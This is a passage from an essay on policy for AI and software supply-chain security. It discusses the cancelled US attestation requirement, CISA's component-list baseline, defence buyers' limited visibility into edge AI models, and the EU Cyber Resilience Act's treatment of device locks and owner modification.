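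The White House budget office cancelled that requirement on 23 January 2026. Its director, Vought (2026), called the old process "unproven and burdensome" in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* and criticised it for neglecting insecure hardware. Each agency now sets its own requirements. It may still use the old form, and its contracts may require suppliers to provide a component list on request. The White House's list of memoranda up to 24 June 2026 includes no replacement policy.

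The US cybersecurity agency CISA updated its baseline for component lists in July (Smith, 2026, *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance*). Agencies that want a list can follow the updated baseline, but the January policy doesn't require them to ask for one.

The old statements would not have exposed a tampered file, because they described a company's general practices. Vought is also right that hardware needs attention, as the attacks on management controllers and encrypted memory show. But the requirement gave every agency the same minimum, and without it an agency with few security staff may not ask a supplier for anything.

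### What buyers cannot see

Government buyers of edge AI often can't find out what is in a model, according to *Edge AI Software Supply Chain Visibility* (Tzoumas, 2026), a white paper on defence purchasing that draws partly on interviews. Its publisher, Latent AI, sells software for running AI on devices, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Tzoumas quotes the company's own AI director as one of the experts.

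She mainly objects that no single standard for documenting AI models is mandatory in defence purchasing. Even if a developer has recorded a model's training data, licences and later changes, it has no general duty to show the record to the government. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told her that the government used to see much more. In Project Maven, an early military AI programme, the government provided the training data, and suppliers had to give it substantial access to source code.

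Tzoumas also raises the familiar problem that, after compression, the file on the device differs from the one a buyer reviewed. Her claim that a compromised foundation model "has no patch" is too strong, because a maker can replace the model, although it has to find a clean one and may need to retrain its adapter.

Public and private buyers in Europe may set stricter security terms for their own purchases than the Cyber Resilience Act requires, though the Act stops member states from adding their own security requirements for selling products it covers. A veterinary chain, for example, could require a build record for the exact compressed file and test results from the device it will receive.

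### Owners who want to change their devices

A device that runs only files signed by its maker can keep out a dishonest contractor, but it also keeps out an owner who wants to repair it or install another model. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't require makers to lock owners out. Its duty to protect integrity concerns changes "not authorised by the user". The Act also applies only to products supplied commercially, so a customer that alters a device for its own use does not become a manufacturer.

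The Act exempts identical spare parts, and it doesn't treat a repair as a substantial modification if the repair leaves the product's purpose and compliance unaffected. A replacement part that differs from the original may have to meet the Act's requirements itself. A separate EU directive on repair restricts software locks on certain consumer goods, including phones, but allows locks that have a legitimate and objective justification.

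One argument for a lock is that a device usually can't distinguish an owner's change from an attacker's. A contractor with the administrator password looks the same to the device as the person who gave it to him. Another is that, under EU liability law, a manufacturer can owe compensation for harm from an unsafe product even if it was not at fault, and missing security updates can make a product unsafe. A manufacturer can also test and support one approved set of files much more reliably than whatever each owner installs.

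But a lock also gives the maker lasting control over a device it has sold. If the company closes or the support period ends, the owner of a locked device can't fix a known flaw or replace a bad AI model. Researchers found the flaws in Unitree's robots by gaining access to their internals, and locks make such independent checks harder. A maker can also use security as an excuse to block competing models or repair shops.

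As a compromise, the veterinary box could let its owner add a signing key by pressing a button inside the locked case. The box would then run the owner's model, show on its screen that someone had changed it, and report the change to the company, which could withdraw support. A contractor could also press the button, but only in person, and he couldn't hide the change.

That compromise is less suitable for the clinic box, because a bad change could harm a patient who has no say in it and may never see the screen. A lock is easier to defend there, at least while the company provides security updates. Once they stop, the company should give the clinic a way to install its own, since a permanent lock would prevent it from fixing flaws found later.
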